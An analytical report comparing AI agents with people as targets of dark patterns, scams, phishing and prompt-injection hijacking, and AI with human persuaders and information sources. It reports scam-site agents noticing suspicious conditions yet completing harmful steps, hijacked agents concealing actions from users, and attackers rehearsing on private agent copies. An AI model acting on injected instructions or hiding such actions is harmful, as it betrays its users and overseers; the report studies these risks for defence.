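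For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) generated 600 web tasks, each with one trick. The agents completed nearly every task and never took the unwanted action when the tricks were absent, but all six did much worse than people when the tricks were present. For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted tricks into 55 real consumer websites and found no detectable overall difference between 29 people and five agents. Three models appeared in both studies.

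| Share of tricks that worked on | *DECEPTICON* | *SusBench* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 34% or 38%, depending on the software around it |

The two studies report almost the same rates for people but different rates for agents. The agent rates differ most for false signs of popularity, such as fake reviews. In *DECEPTICON*, these worked on GPT-5 89% of the time and on people 18% of the time. In *SusBench*, they worked on either less than 10% of the time.

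The most likely explanation is that the tricks differed. Cuvin and colleagues had a model write their tricks, let an agent attempt each task, and used the outcome to make the trick harder. They did this only once, to avoid fitting the tricks too closely to the agent, but they did not tune them against people. This can't be the whole explanation, because in another 100 tasks from real websites, the tricks still worked on 55% to 71% of agents' attempts and 33% of people's.

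How an agent compares with people also depends on the software that connects the model to the browser. In *SusBench*, agents that received the page's underlying code along with a picture of it avoided at least 93% of pop-up advertisements. Agents that saw only the picture avoided 66%, and people 86%. The human baseline also depends on who is tested. Guo and colleagues' participants were well educated, with a median age of 25, and all shopped online every week. Earlier research found that older and less educated people fall for dark patterns more often, so the same agents might have outperformed a more typical group.

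Newer agents still fall for outright fraud. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and sent agents to them with ordinary errands. Six models, mostly small and fast ones, completed the harmful step on 11% to 35% of the sites. When the researchers asked the same models whether a site was a scam, they recognised 88% to 100% of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% of the scams when asked, but completed the harmful step on 35% of the sites when it had an errand to finish. Some agents noted a suspicious condition and proceeded anyway, treating the user's request as permission. An agent's ability to recognise a scam when asked is therefore a poor guide to what it will do during a task. No people took this test, so it doesn't show whether agents are easier to deceive than people are.

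### Phishing tests of employees

Companies regularly send their staff fake phishing emails, so there are plenty of human failure rates to compare with an agent's. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites rates of about 9% to 20% for people in controlled simulations and reports that email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. But the 97% figure comes from agents whose system prompts had been optimised to make them fail, so it isn't a fair comparison with ordinary people.

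The rate at which employees are deceived also depends heavily on the email. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system over eight months. About 2% of recipients fell for the least effective email and about 31% for the most effective. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once. Someone comparing an agent with employees could therefore choose 2%, 31% or over 50% as the baseline from this one study.

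Even with a fair choice of email, phishing tests of employees and hijacking tests of agents measure different things. An employee usually fails by clicking a link, after which a real attacker would still need a password or a payment, whereas an agent fails by completing the attacker's whole task. The employee may have access to one account, while the agent may already be logged in to several. The biggest difference is the number of attempts. Employees receive a few test emails a year, and one who becomes suspicious can warn the others. An attacker can practise on a private copy of a commercial agent as often as the budget allows, and the eventual victim sees none of the failures.

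The agent may also add to the risk from the employee instead of replacing it. If an attack on the employee succeeds 2% of the time, and an independent attack on an agent reading the same inbox succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 2.98%. Installing the agent has then raised the risk by almost half, even though the agent is harder to fool than the employee.

### The test attack as a baseline

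The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on which attacks testers use, as well as on the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models, on a public benchmark (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and specialists from the UK's AI Security Institute then designed new attacks using some of the benchmark's tasks and tried them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

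Both results come from the same model. With the standard attacks as the baseline, it looks fairly safe and does better than its predecessor, but a real attacker would behave more like the specialists. The model dates from October 2024, so neither figure describes current agents, though a similar gap appeared in newer ones two years later.

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six email agents phishing messages from public collections, many about twenty years old. Every agent caught every message. The researchers then used each agent's responses to improve the attacks on it, and four of the six did much worse. Claude Sonnet 5 still caught everything. The batches were small, and the agents only chose actions without carrying them out, so the exact rates mean little. But a company that had tested its agents only on the old emails would have found no difference between the best and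 the worst.

The choice of attack affects the human baseline just as much. If an agent faces specialists who rehearse their attacks, the fair comparison is with an employee facing a fraudster who has studied that employee. Ordinary phishing simulations don't include such a fraudster.

### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

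1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 100, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that resists 99% of attacks is more likely than not to fail at least once against an attacker who can try 100 times.

Real attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The actual rates are lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others, and an agent that has withstood ninety attempts is probably in one of the hard ones. CAISI found the same pattern across five hijacking tasks, where 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%. Assuming independence can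 also underestimate the success rate, because an attacker who learns from failures may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

Anthropic's system cards give rates for several settings. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 and, in May, those for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the July figures for Opus 5.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
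| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8 | General benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | General benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

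Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Two months earlier, attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser had succeeded about 31% of the time, but that was the rate before safeguards, so part of the improvement may come from the safeguards. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

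Comparing one card with another is risky for the same reason. Opus 4.8 looks worse at coding than Opus 4.6 did, but that could be because the model is weaker, the attacker is stronger, or both. To learn whether a newer agent is safer, a customer needs results from testing both models against the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, in the setting where the agent will work.

### A thousand people and a thousand copies

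Suppose a company employs 1,000 people who read email, and each independently has a 2% chance of falling for a certain attack. The expected number of failures is 20. If the company instead uses 1,000 identical agents, and the attack has a 2% chance of working on all of them and a 98% chance of working on none, the expected number is still 20.

Among the 1,000 people, usually between about 11 and 29 will fail, and the chance that all of them fail is smaller than one in 10¹⁶⁰⁰. With the agents, there is a 2% chance that all of them fail. If the company faces 50 different attacks of this kind in a year, the chance that at least one makes every agent fail is about 64%.

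This is correlated failure, in which many copies of a system fail at once because they share the same weakness. Its degree matters. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two agents, the standard deviation of the number of failures, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

√( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ] )

For n = 1,000 and p = 2%, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 4.4 when ρ is 0, 44 when ρ is 0.1, and 140 when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.1 therefore makes the outcome ten times as variable as no correlation does, while the average stays at 20. A study that reports only average failure rates can't detect this difference.

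Real agents fall somewhere between the two extremes. Copies of one model have different inboxes and standing instructions, and a model can respond differently to the same text at different times. But CAISI's new attacks, designed for one simulated workplace, also worked in three other environments. Different models can also share weaknesses. Tan and colleagues used the failures of their first six agents to write one general recipe for phishing emails, then tried it on nine others. Four of the nine caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45% of the requests, while others resisted well.

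People's failures aren't independent either. An email that fools 31% of a hospital's staff exploits something those people have in common. But employees differ in experience, mood and what they are doing when the email arrives, and the first to become suspicious can raise the alarm.

Correlation also has an advantage. In the example, 98% of attacks succeed against no agent, while almost every attack succeeds against at least one of the 1,000 people. If a single stolen password would be a disaster for a company, it might reasonably prefer the agents. A company that can cope with 20 stolen passwords but not 1,000 should prefer the people, or use agents built on several different models.

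### What each success costs

Even if attacks succeeded equally often against employees and agents, the loss per successful attack could differ. Suppose an attack fools an employee 10% of the time and costs the company $1,000 when it succeeds, while an attack on an agent succeeds 1% of the time and costs $50,000. The expected loss per attempt is $100 for the employee and $500 for the agent.

Permissions account for much of the difference. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who hijacks a system could do whatever its tools allow. CAISI's five hijacking tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Averaging the success rates of such tasks hides the severity of each attack, which matters most, since file theft can do more harm than harmless emails even if it rarely succeeds.

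An agent's speed makes the damage harder to contain. A deceived employee may take an hour to find and send the documents a fraudster wants, and may have second thoughts in that time. An agent can search the whole mailbox and send the results before its user looks at the screen. Varonis adds that a hijacked agent can write to colleagues from a genuine company account, so the next victims have less reason to be suspicious.

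The user may also never find out. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a contest in which attackers tried to hijack agents and hide it from the user. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that every model sometimes failed. Fraud against people often goes unnoticed too, so the difference is one of degree. But an employee who sent the documents can at least remember doing it, while a user who delegated the work may have seen only a tidy summary.

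### Whether agents are easier to fix

The best reply on behalf of agents is that companies can patch, log and restrict them in ways that don't work on people. A developer who finds a better defence can give it to every copy at once. When Anthropic improved the safeguards on its browser agent, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 fell from 7.6% to 1.4%, even though the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes another defence, which still led to a deceptive outcome once in 315 tests on one set of manipulative pages and 4.5% of the time on another. In the hospital study, training lowered the employees' failure rate by less than two percentage points.

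Software can also record everything an agent read and did. An investigator can use that record to replay the attack, find the other agents that read the same page and test whether a fix works, which isn't possible with an employee's memory. Logs can also reveal an attack in preparation because, as David C notes, attackers usually have to refine their methods and leave failed attempts behind. They give less warning if the attacker rehearsed elsewhere.

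Patches for prompt injection don't always last. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, and noted comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. An organisation that switches models therefore can't assume that the new one will resist prompt injection as well as the old one did. Developers also tend to test a patch against attacks they already know, which is the weakness CAISI exposed.

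Restrictions are more dependable, but employers use them on people too. A refund cap works equally well on a human and an AI customer service worker, so a fair comparison gives both the same cap. Companies can restrict agents more tightly than employees, though. Few employees would accept losing access to the customer database every time they opened a stranger's email, but software can enforce that rule on an agent.

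These safeguards make agents less useful. When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence warning about scams, their agents fell for fewer scams but also completed fewer tasks on legitimate sites. An agent that has to ask for approval before every payment or first message to a new contact saves its user less time, and a user who has approved a hundred harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

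## Human persuaders as the baseline for AI persuasion

Researchers studying how well AI can change people's minds have compared it with no message at all, written messages, volunteers, champion debaters and real campaign adverts. These comparisons measure different things, but people often mix them together when they claim that AI is or isn't "more persuasive than humans".

| Baseline | What a comparison with it can show |
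| --- | --- |
| No persuasive message | Whether the AI changes minds at all |
| A written message from the same AI | What conversation adds to text |
| An untrained person | Whether the AI does better than ordinary effort |
| A paid or expert persuader | Whether the AI could replace skilled people |
| Real campaign material | Whether a campaign would gain by switching to AI |

A chatbot that changes minds when the alternative is silence may still do no better than a pamphlet.

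### What conversation adds to text

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved the average rating 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it 10.6 points.

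Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversation had a larger effect than the message, by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. The message therefore achieved about two-thirds of the effect of conversation, and a campaign could print it on a leaflet.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor ones tailored to the reader were clearly better than a generic one. This contradicts the larger experiment less than it seems to, because a study needs a very large sample to detect a gain of three points. But it is a reason not to assume that the 41% holds in every setting.

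No human persuader took part in the 2025 experiments, so they can't show whether a person would have done as well.

### From volunteers to champion debaters

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates with either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. GPT-4 with those details had 81.2% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement with its side than a human opponent without them.

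News reports often gave the result as 64.4%, which is the odds of 1.812 to 1 converted to a probability (1.812 ÷ 2.812). This is the chance that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human in cases where their persuasiveness differed. It is not the share of participants GPT-4 persuaded.

A correction has weakened the experiment as evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive, which is how it was widely read. The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal details than without them, but when Salvi and colleagues recalculated the comparison in their *Author Correction* (2026), the difference was not statistically significant. The details raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% interval from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise. The result was clearer in the much larger UK experiments, where personal information added 0.43 points on average and never more than one.

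Human persuaders who are unpaid or indifferent make a weak baseline for AI persuasion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with humans who were paid for success. Some of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz for money, while others tried to steer them by chat towards a right or wrong answer. Claude did the same with a separate group of quiz takers. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude, compared with 59.9% when it was a paid human.

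Claude's lead over human persuaders looks larger when both are compared with a third group, who took the quiz alone. When persuaders argued for wrong answers, people followed Claude 46% of the time and humans 35% of the time, a ratio of about 1.3. But people working alone already got about 30% of the questions wrong. Compared with them, Claude lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points and humans by 8, so Claude's effect was nearly twice as large.

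Claude's lead was also about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point with each later question. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the overall lead over humans was too small to distinguish from chance, though that comparison used the human persuaders from the first study.

Averaging over many experiments hides these differences. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found an overall gap between AI and human persuaders that was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Similarly, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that AI-written messages worked about as well as those written by lay people. But the meta-analysis pooled studies of models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 and combined single messages with conversations.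 According to the published version, its subgroups were too small to reveal some differences between models.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest human baselines so far. It reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table gives the average change in agreement, in points out of 100, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

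| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was 2.7 times as persuasive as ordinary workers and 1.4 times as persuasive as coached debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research before their first attempt, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first four groups tested (everyone except the canvassers) had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

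The AI led because it wrote longer messages and wrote them faster. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

That restriction is fair for testing whether AI argues better than an expert, and the result is then a tie. An estimate of what a campaign gains from using AI should leave it out, because no campaign would slow its chatbot down. However, a campaign would also let its human staff paste in prepared answers, which the experiment prevented, so the human baseline was somewhat weaker than a well-organised team of people could be.

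In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence, but the sums were small and people had just received the money.

### Campaign adverts and doorstep conversations

Adverts are a more realistic baseline for AI persuasion than world-champion debaters, because a voter who never talks to a political chatbot is more likely to encounter an advert. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. In the US, the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards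 her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved around 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

Lin and colleagues noted that these effects were larger than those usually found for video adverts, but the advert figures came from other experiments with different participants and settings. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants in Lin's study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how the results would carry over to a real campaign.

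Two studies by overlapping teams compared chatbots with adverts in the same experiment. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on 10,417 people. The chatbots and the human-made video adverts had about the same effect immediately afterwards and, in the one experiment that included a follow-up, five weeks later.

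*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with models from 2025. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition, the advert raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The advert for that issue failed to load, so the team estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a result from its earlier study.

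The parity of early 2025 therefore reflected the models of the time. But some of the chatbots' lead may come from people spending longer with them than with the advert. The advert lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas a typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot.

Both the adverts and the chatbots had a captive audience in these experiments. Outside these experiments, adverts persuade people much less. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments found minimal persuasive effects from campaign contact in American general elections. Long conversations are an exception. In a 2016 field experiment, the same two researchers found that canvassers who talked with people at their doors could durably reduce prejudice against transgender people. Chatbots imitate this kind of conversation, but a chatbot on a website doesn't start with someone's attention, as a canvasser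 does once somebody has opened the door.

### From one conversation to an electorate

An AI that is no more persuasive than a human can still persuade far more people, as with phishing emails. The median canvasser in the 2026 experiments had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. Chen and Kalla's team paid about five cents for computing per chatbot conversation, so 10,000 would cost about $500. If the canvasser and the chatbot each persuade one person in twenty, both persuade 500 people, but the canvasser needs years.

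For a whole population, the calculation is:

total effect = people reached × share who engage × change per person × share that lasts

Most experiments measure how much each person's views change, and some measure how long the change lasts. The experiments pay people to take part, which fixes the share who engage at nearly 100%.

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the missing terms. They bought adverts on Meta inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and one version offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages. The team compared the chatbot with YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip. They assumed that an advert's real effect is only 1% of its effect in the experiment, but didn't reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way. The table arranges their figures according to the formula.

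| | Chatbot advertised on Meta | YouTube advert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People reached | 130 million | 42 million |
| Share who engage | 0.88% | 100% |
| Immediate change | 13 points | 0.13 points |
| Share that lasts a month | 38% | 38% |
| People persuaded | about 57,000 | 21,000 |

The difference in the bottom row comes from the number of people reached. Per million people reached, the chatbot persuades about 440 and the advert 500. On these assumptions, the chatbot's effect on each participant is a hundred times as large, but fewer than one in a hundred people reached talk to it, which cancels this advantage.

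Reach and engagement also vary more than persuasiveness does. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* notes that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. In the 2026 experiments on political attitudes, the AI was less than three times as persuasive as even the least persuasive group of humans. A campaign would therefore usually gain more from a bigger audience than from a better argument.

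How long the effect lasts also matters. In the UK experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the 2026 experiments after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. An effect that fades this fast matters most in the last days before a vote, unless the persuasion is repeated.

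The formula also requires deciding what counts as a change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A large shift on an agreement scale therefore can't substitute for measuring votes, donations or signatures.

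### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They spent $199.74 on a Meta advertisement that offered users no payment and got 55 conversations, counting anyone who wrote at least one message. With five cents of computing added, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in twenty leaves a lasting change, each persuaded voter costs about $74. Paying Meta users to chat brought this down to $53, and recruiting people through the survey company Prolific brought it down to $48. But Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 persuaded voters.

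The $100 figure for ordinary campaigning depends heavily on two assumptions, and changing them reverses the result. Campaign practitioners told the team that 1,000 views of an advert cost about $50 near an election, although the cost in Google's own data was $2.70 to $8.10. The team also asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of an advert's experimental effect survives in the real world. Their median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest answer, 1%.

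| Assumptions | Chatbot | Advert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | $74 | $100 |
| Advert at Google's highest price | $74 | $16 |
| Advert keeps 14% of its effect | $74 | $7 |
| Advert and chatbot both keep 14% | about $530 | $7 |

Chen and colleagues said the exercise was a way of finding bounds and acknowledged that they might be overstating the chatbot's effect. The published figures don't establish that chatbots are cheaper. In those figures, each person who changed position on one policy is also counted as a vote gained, although someone can change their mind about college tuition and still vote the same way.

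Getting someone to start talking accounted for $3.63 of the $3.68 spent on each conversation. If the AI had been free to run, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen by only a dollar, from $74 to $73. If the AI had been 50% more persuasive, as the newer models were compared with adverts on immigration, the cost would have fallen to $49. Doubling the share of people who responded to the advertisement would have cut it to $37.

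AI saves a good deal of money compared with human staff holding the same conversations. If a campaign pays staff $15 an hour and each conversation takes 14 minutes, labour adds $3.50 to the $3.63 recruitment cost and raises the cost per persuaded voter to about $143. Few campaigns would pay that if adverts cost anywhere near the lower estimates, so human text chats may be the wrong baseline for mass persuasion.

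A company whose assistant people already consult every day would avoid the main expense, which is advertising to get people into conversations. At five cents per conversation and one lasting change in every twenty, it would pay about $1 per persuaded voter. Its users would still have to bring up politics or tolerate the assistant doing so, and they might leave if they noticed it trying to persuade them.

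### Whether fears about misinformation are overblown

Some researchers doubt that AI will do much to public opinion. In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) answered fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. Their baseline was the misinformation people already produced without AI.

Some researchers argued that making more misinformation would have little effect because it was already cheap to make and the internet held far more than anyone read. The average internet user sees very little of it. Most of it is consumed by a small group of active users, many of them strong partisans or distrustful of institutions, who can already find as much as they want. Demand limits its spread, and AI doesn't give people more time to read.

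Better quality may not matter much either. Photoshop has long let people make convincing false images, yet journalists and fact-checkers had more trouble with real pictures taken out of context and crude edits such as cropping. If a mislabelled photograph is enough to deceive people, a propagandist gains little from a perfect fake. News organisations can also use AI to improve their work. Because people see much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall.

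A language model doesn't supply the data and advertising systems needed to get personalized messages to particular people. Simon and colleagues thought that the cost of reaching people would remain the main constraint, and that political advertising, tailored or not, would keep having small effects. They acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with strong news media.

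This argument has held up well for text and images that people come across online. The meta-analysis found AI about as persuasive as humans, the UK experiments found little gain from using personal data, and the Meta advertisements confirmed that reaching people costs much more than generating words. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) restates the argument as it applies to current AI. It predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. It predicts the largest effects where AI lets groups with few resources produce propaganda and monitor people, and where governments build their preferred narratives into the models.

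One reply is that a conversation differs from an article or a fake photograph. Simon and colleagues mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with many people and then mislead them, but set the idea aside as speculative. By 2026, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, and hundreds of millions of people were talking to general-purpose chatbots every week.

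There is good evidence that conversation persuades people who weren't looking to be persuaded. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of those who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. This counts against the idea that people simply reject information they don't like. The researchers paid participants to have the conversation, so the result doesn't show that people would seek it out.

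The evidence that continuing contact makes AI more persuasive is much weaker. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in a ten-question quiz. After quiz takers had confidently identified one of Claude's answers as wrong, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. But ten questions are too few to show how people respond after months with an assistant that is usually right, and people who trust a source may check each answer less closely.

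Privacy may be a greater advantage. Simon and colleagues credited journalists and fact-checkers with keeping misinformation rare in wealthy democracies. They can correct a false article that thousands of people have seen, but not a claim made once in a private chat. None of these experiments measured how much this privacy matters.

A second reply concerns accuracy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, they estimated that about 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

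People seem to respond to the number of claims a model makes rather than to the false ones in particular, and a model that makes many claims probably gets more of them wrong. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05).

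Someone who would never visit a conspiracy website can still pick up false claims by asking a chatbot an ordinary question about immigration, which weakens the argument that demand limits misinformation. But without the chatbot, that person might have relied on a misleading advert or a partisan friend. Some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a voter could come away better or worse informed depending on which model the campaign chose.

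## How trust in AI assistants changes the comparison

A voter who picks up a false claim from a chatbot could often have found the same claim on a website. It seems to follow that the chatbot added no risk, but this assumes that people check, believe and act on the two versions to the same degree. The quantity to compare is

chance of harm per question = chance of a bad answer × chance that the user acts on it

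The second chance concerns bad answers only. A user who trusts an assistant in general but catches its mistakes runs little risk.

In this invented example, an assistant makes fewer mistakes than a search engine but does more harm.

| | Search engine | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a bad answer | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the user acts on a bad answer | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of harm per question | 2% | 3% |

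If an AI assistant errs half as often as the web, but people are three times as likely to act on its errors, harm rises by half. This holds even if all its wrong answers are also on the web. At half the error rate, the assistant reduces harm only if people are less than twice as likely to act on its errors.

The calculation leaves out a benefit of trust. If people act on good answers at the same rates as bad ones, 18% of questions to the search engine end with someone following good advice, compared with 57% of questions to the assistant.

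### The same text with and without an AI label

The most direct way to test whether people believe AI as readily as other sources is to show them identical text and change only its stated origin. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, did this with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. All the answers came from Google's AI summaries, but some participants saw them presented as AI search and others as traditional search.

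On average, people trusted the text less when they thought AI had produced it, and were less willing to share it. The drop in trust did not hold up in one statistical check, though the drop in willingness to share did. People in the AI group also spent longer on the results than those in the traditional group. If these effects were all that mattered, a false answer from an assistant would do slightly less harm than the same words on a web page.

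Adding references to the AI text also raised trust in it, and invented or broken references raised trust as much as valid ones. A company can therefore make people rely more on its assistant without making it more accurate.

Labels may also change beliefs more than actions. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* attributed advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. By the study's measure of effect size, the named source explained about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, but only about 1% in whether they thought someone should take it.

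Labeling an AI as an AI doesn't prevent it from persuading people either. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, AI swayed voters who knew they were talking to an AI. Because all of the voters knew, the experiments can't show whether knowing weakened the effect.

### What people do with a wrong answer

Label experiments hold the text constant, but an assistant replaces a page of links with one answer. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) compares the tools as a whole. In the study, 90 people chose between pairs of cars by working out which had more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5.

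On four routine comparisons, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% with the AI tool and 92% with search), and the AI group took half as long. For the fifth, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the tool tended to get wrong. Accuracy on that question was 93% with search and 47% with AI. Everyone who got a wrong answer from the tool acted on it. Nobody looked up the figure again, even though the cargo space was very small for a large car. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

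If the estimates are right, the AI tool gains 3 points on a routine question and loses 46 on a hard one, so it lowers average accuracy only if more than about 6% of questions are hard. The 3-point gain could be due to chance, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but people who rarely see a mistake may have less reason to look for one.

In a second experiment, the tool coloured low-confidence figures as a warning, and accuracy on the hard question rose from 26% to between 53% and 58%. However, Li and Aral found that colouring text by confidence lowered trust, even when it marked high-confidence passages as well as doubtful ones.

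More recent experiments on reliance have mostly compared people who have AI with people who have no help. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for handing one's reasoning over to AI. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, their participants could consult a chatbot if they wished. People without AI were right about 46% of the time. People with access to the chatbot were right 71% of the time when it was right and 31% of the time when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed more than 90% of its correct advice and about 80% of its incorrect advice. Wharton Executive Education (2026) adds that access to AI raised people's confidence even though the AI was wrong about half the time.

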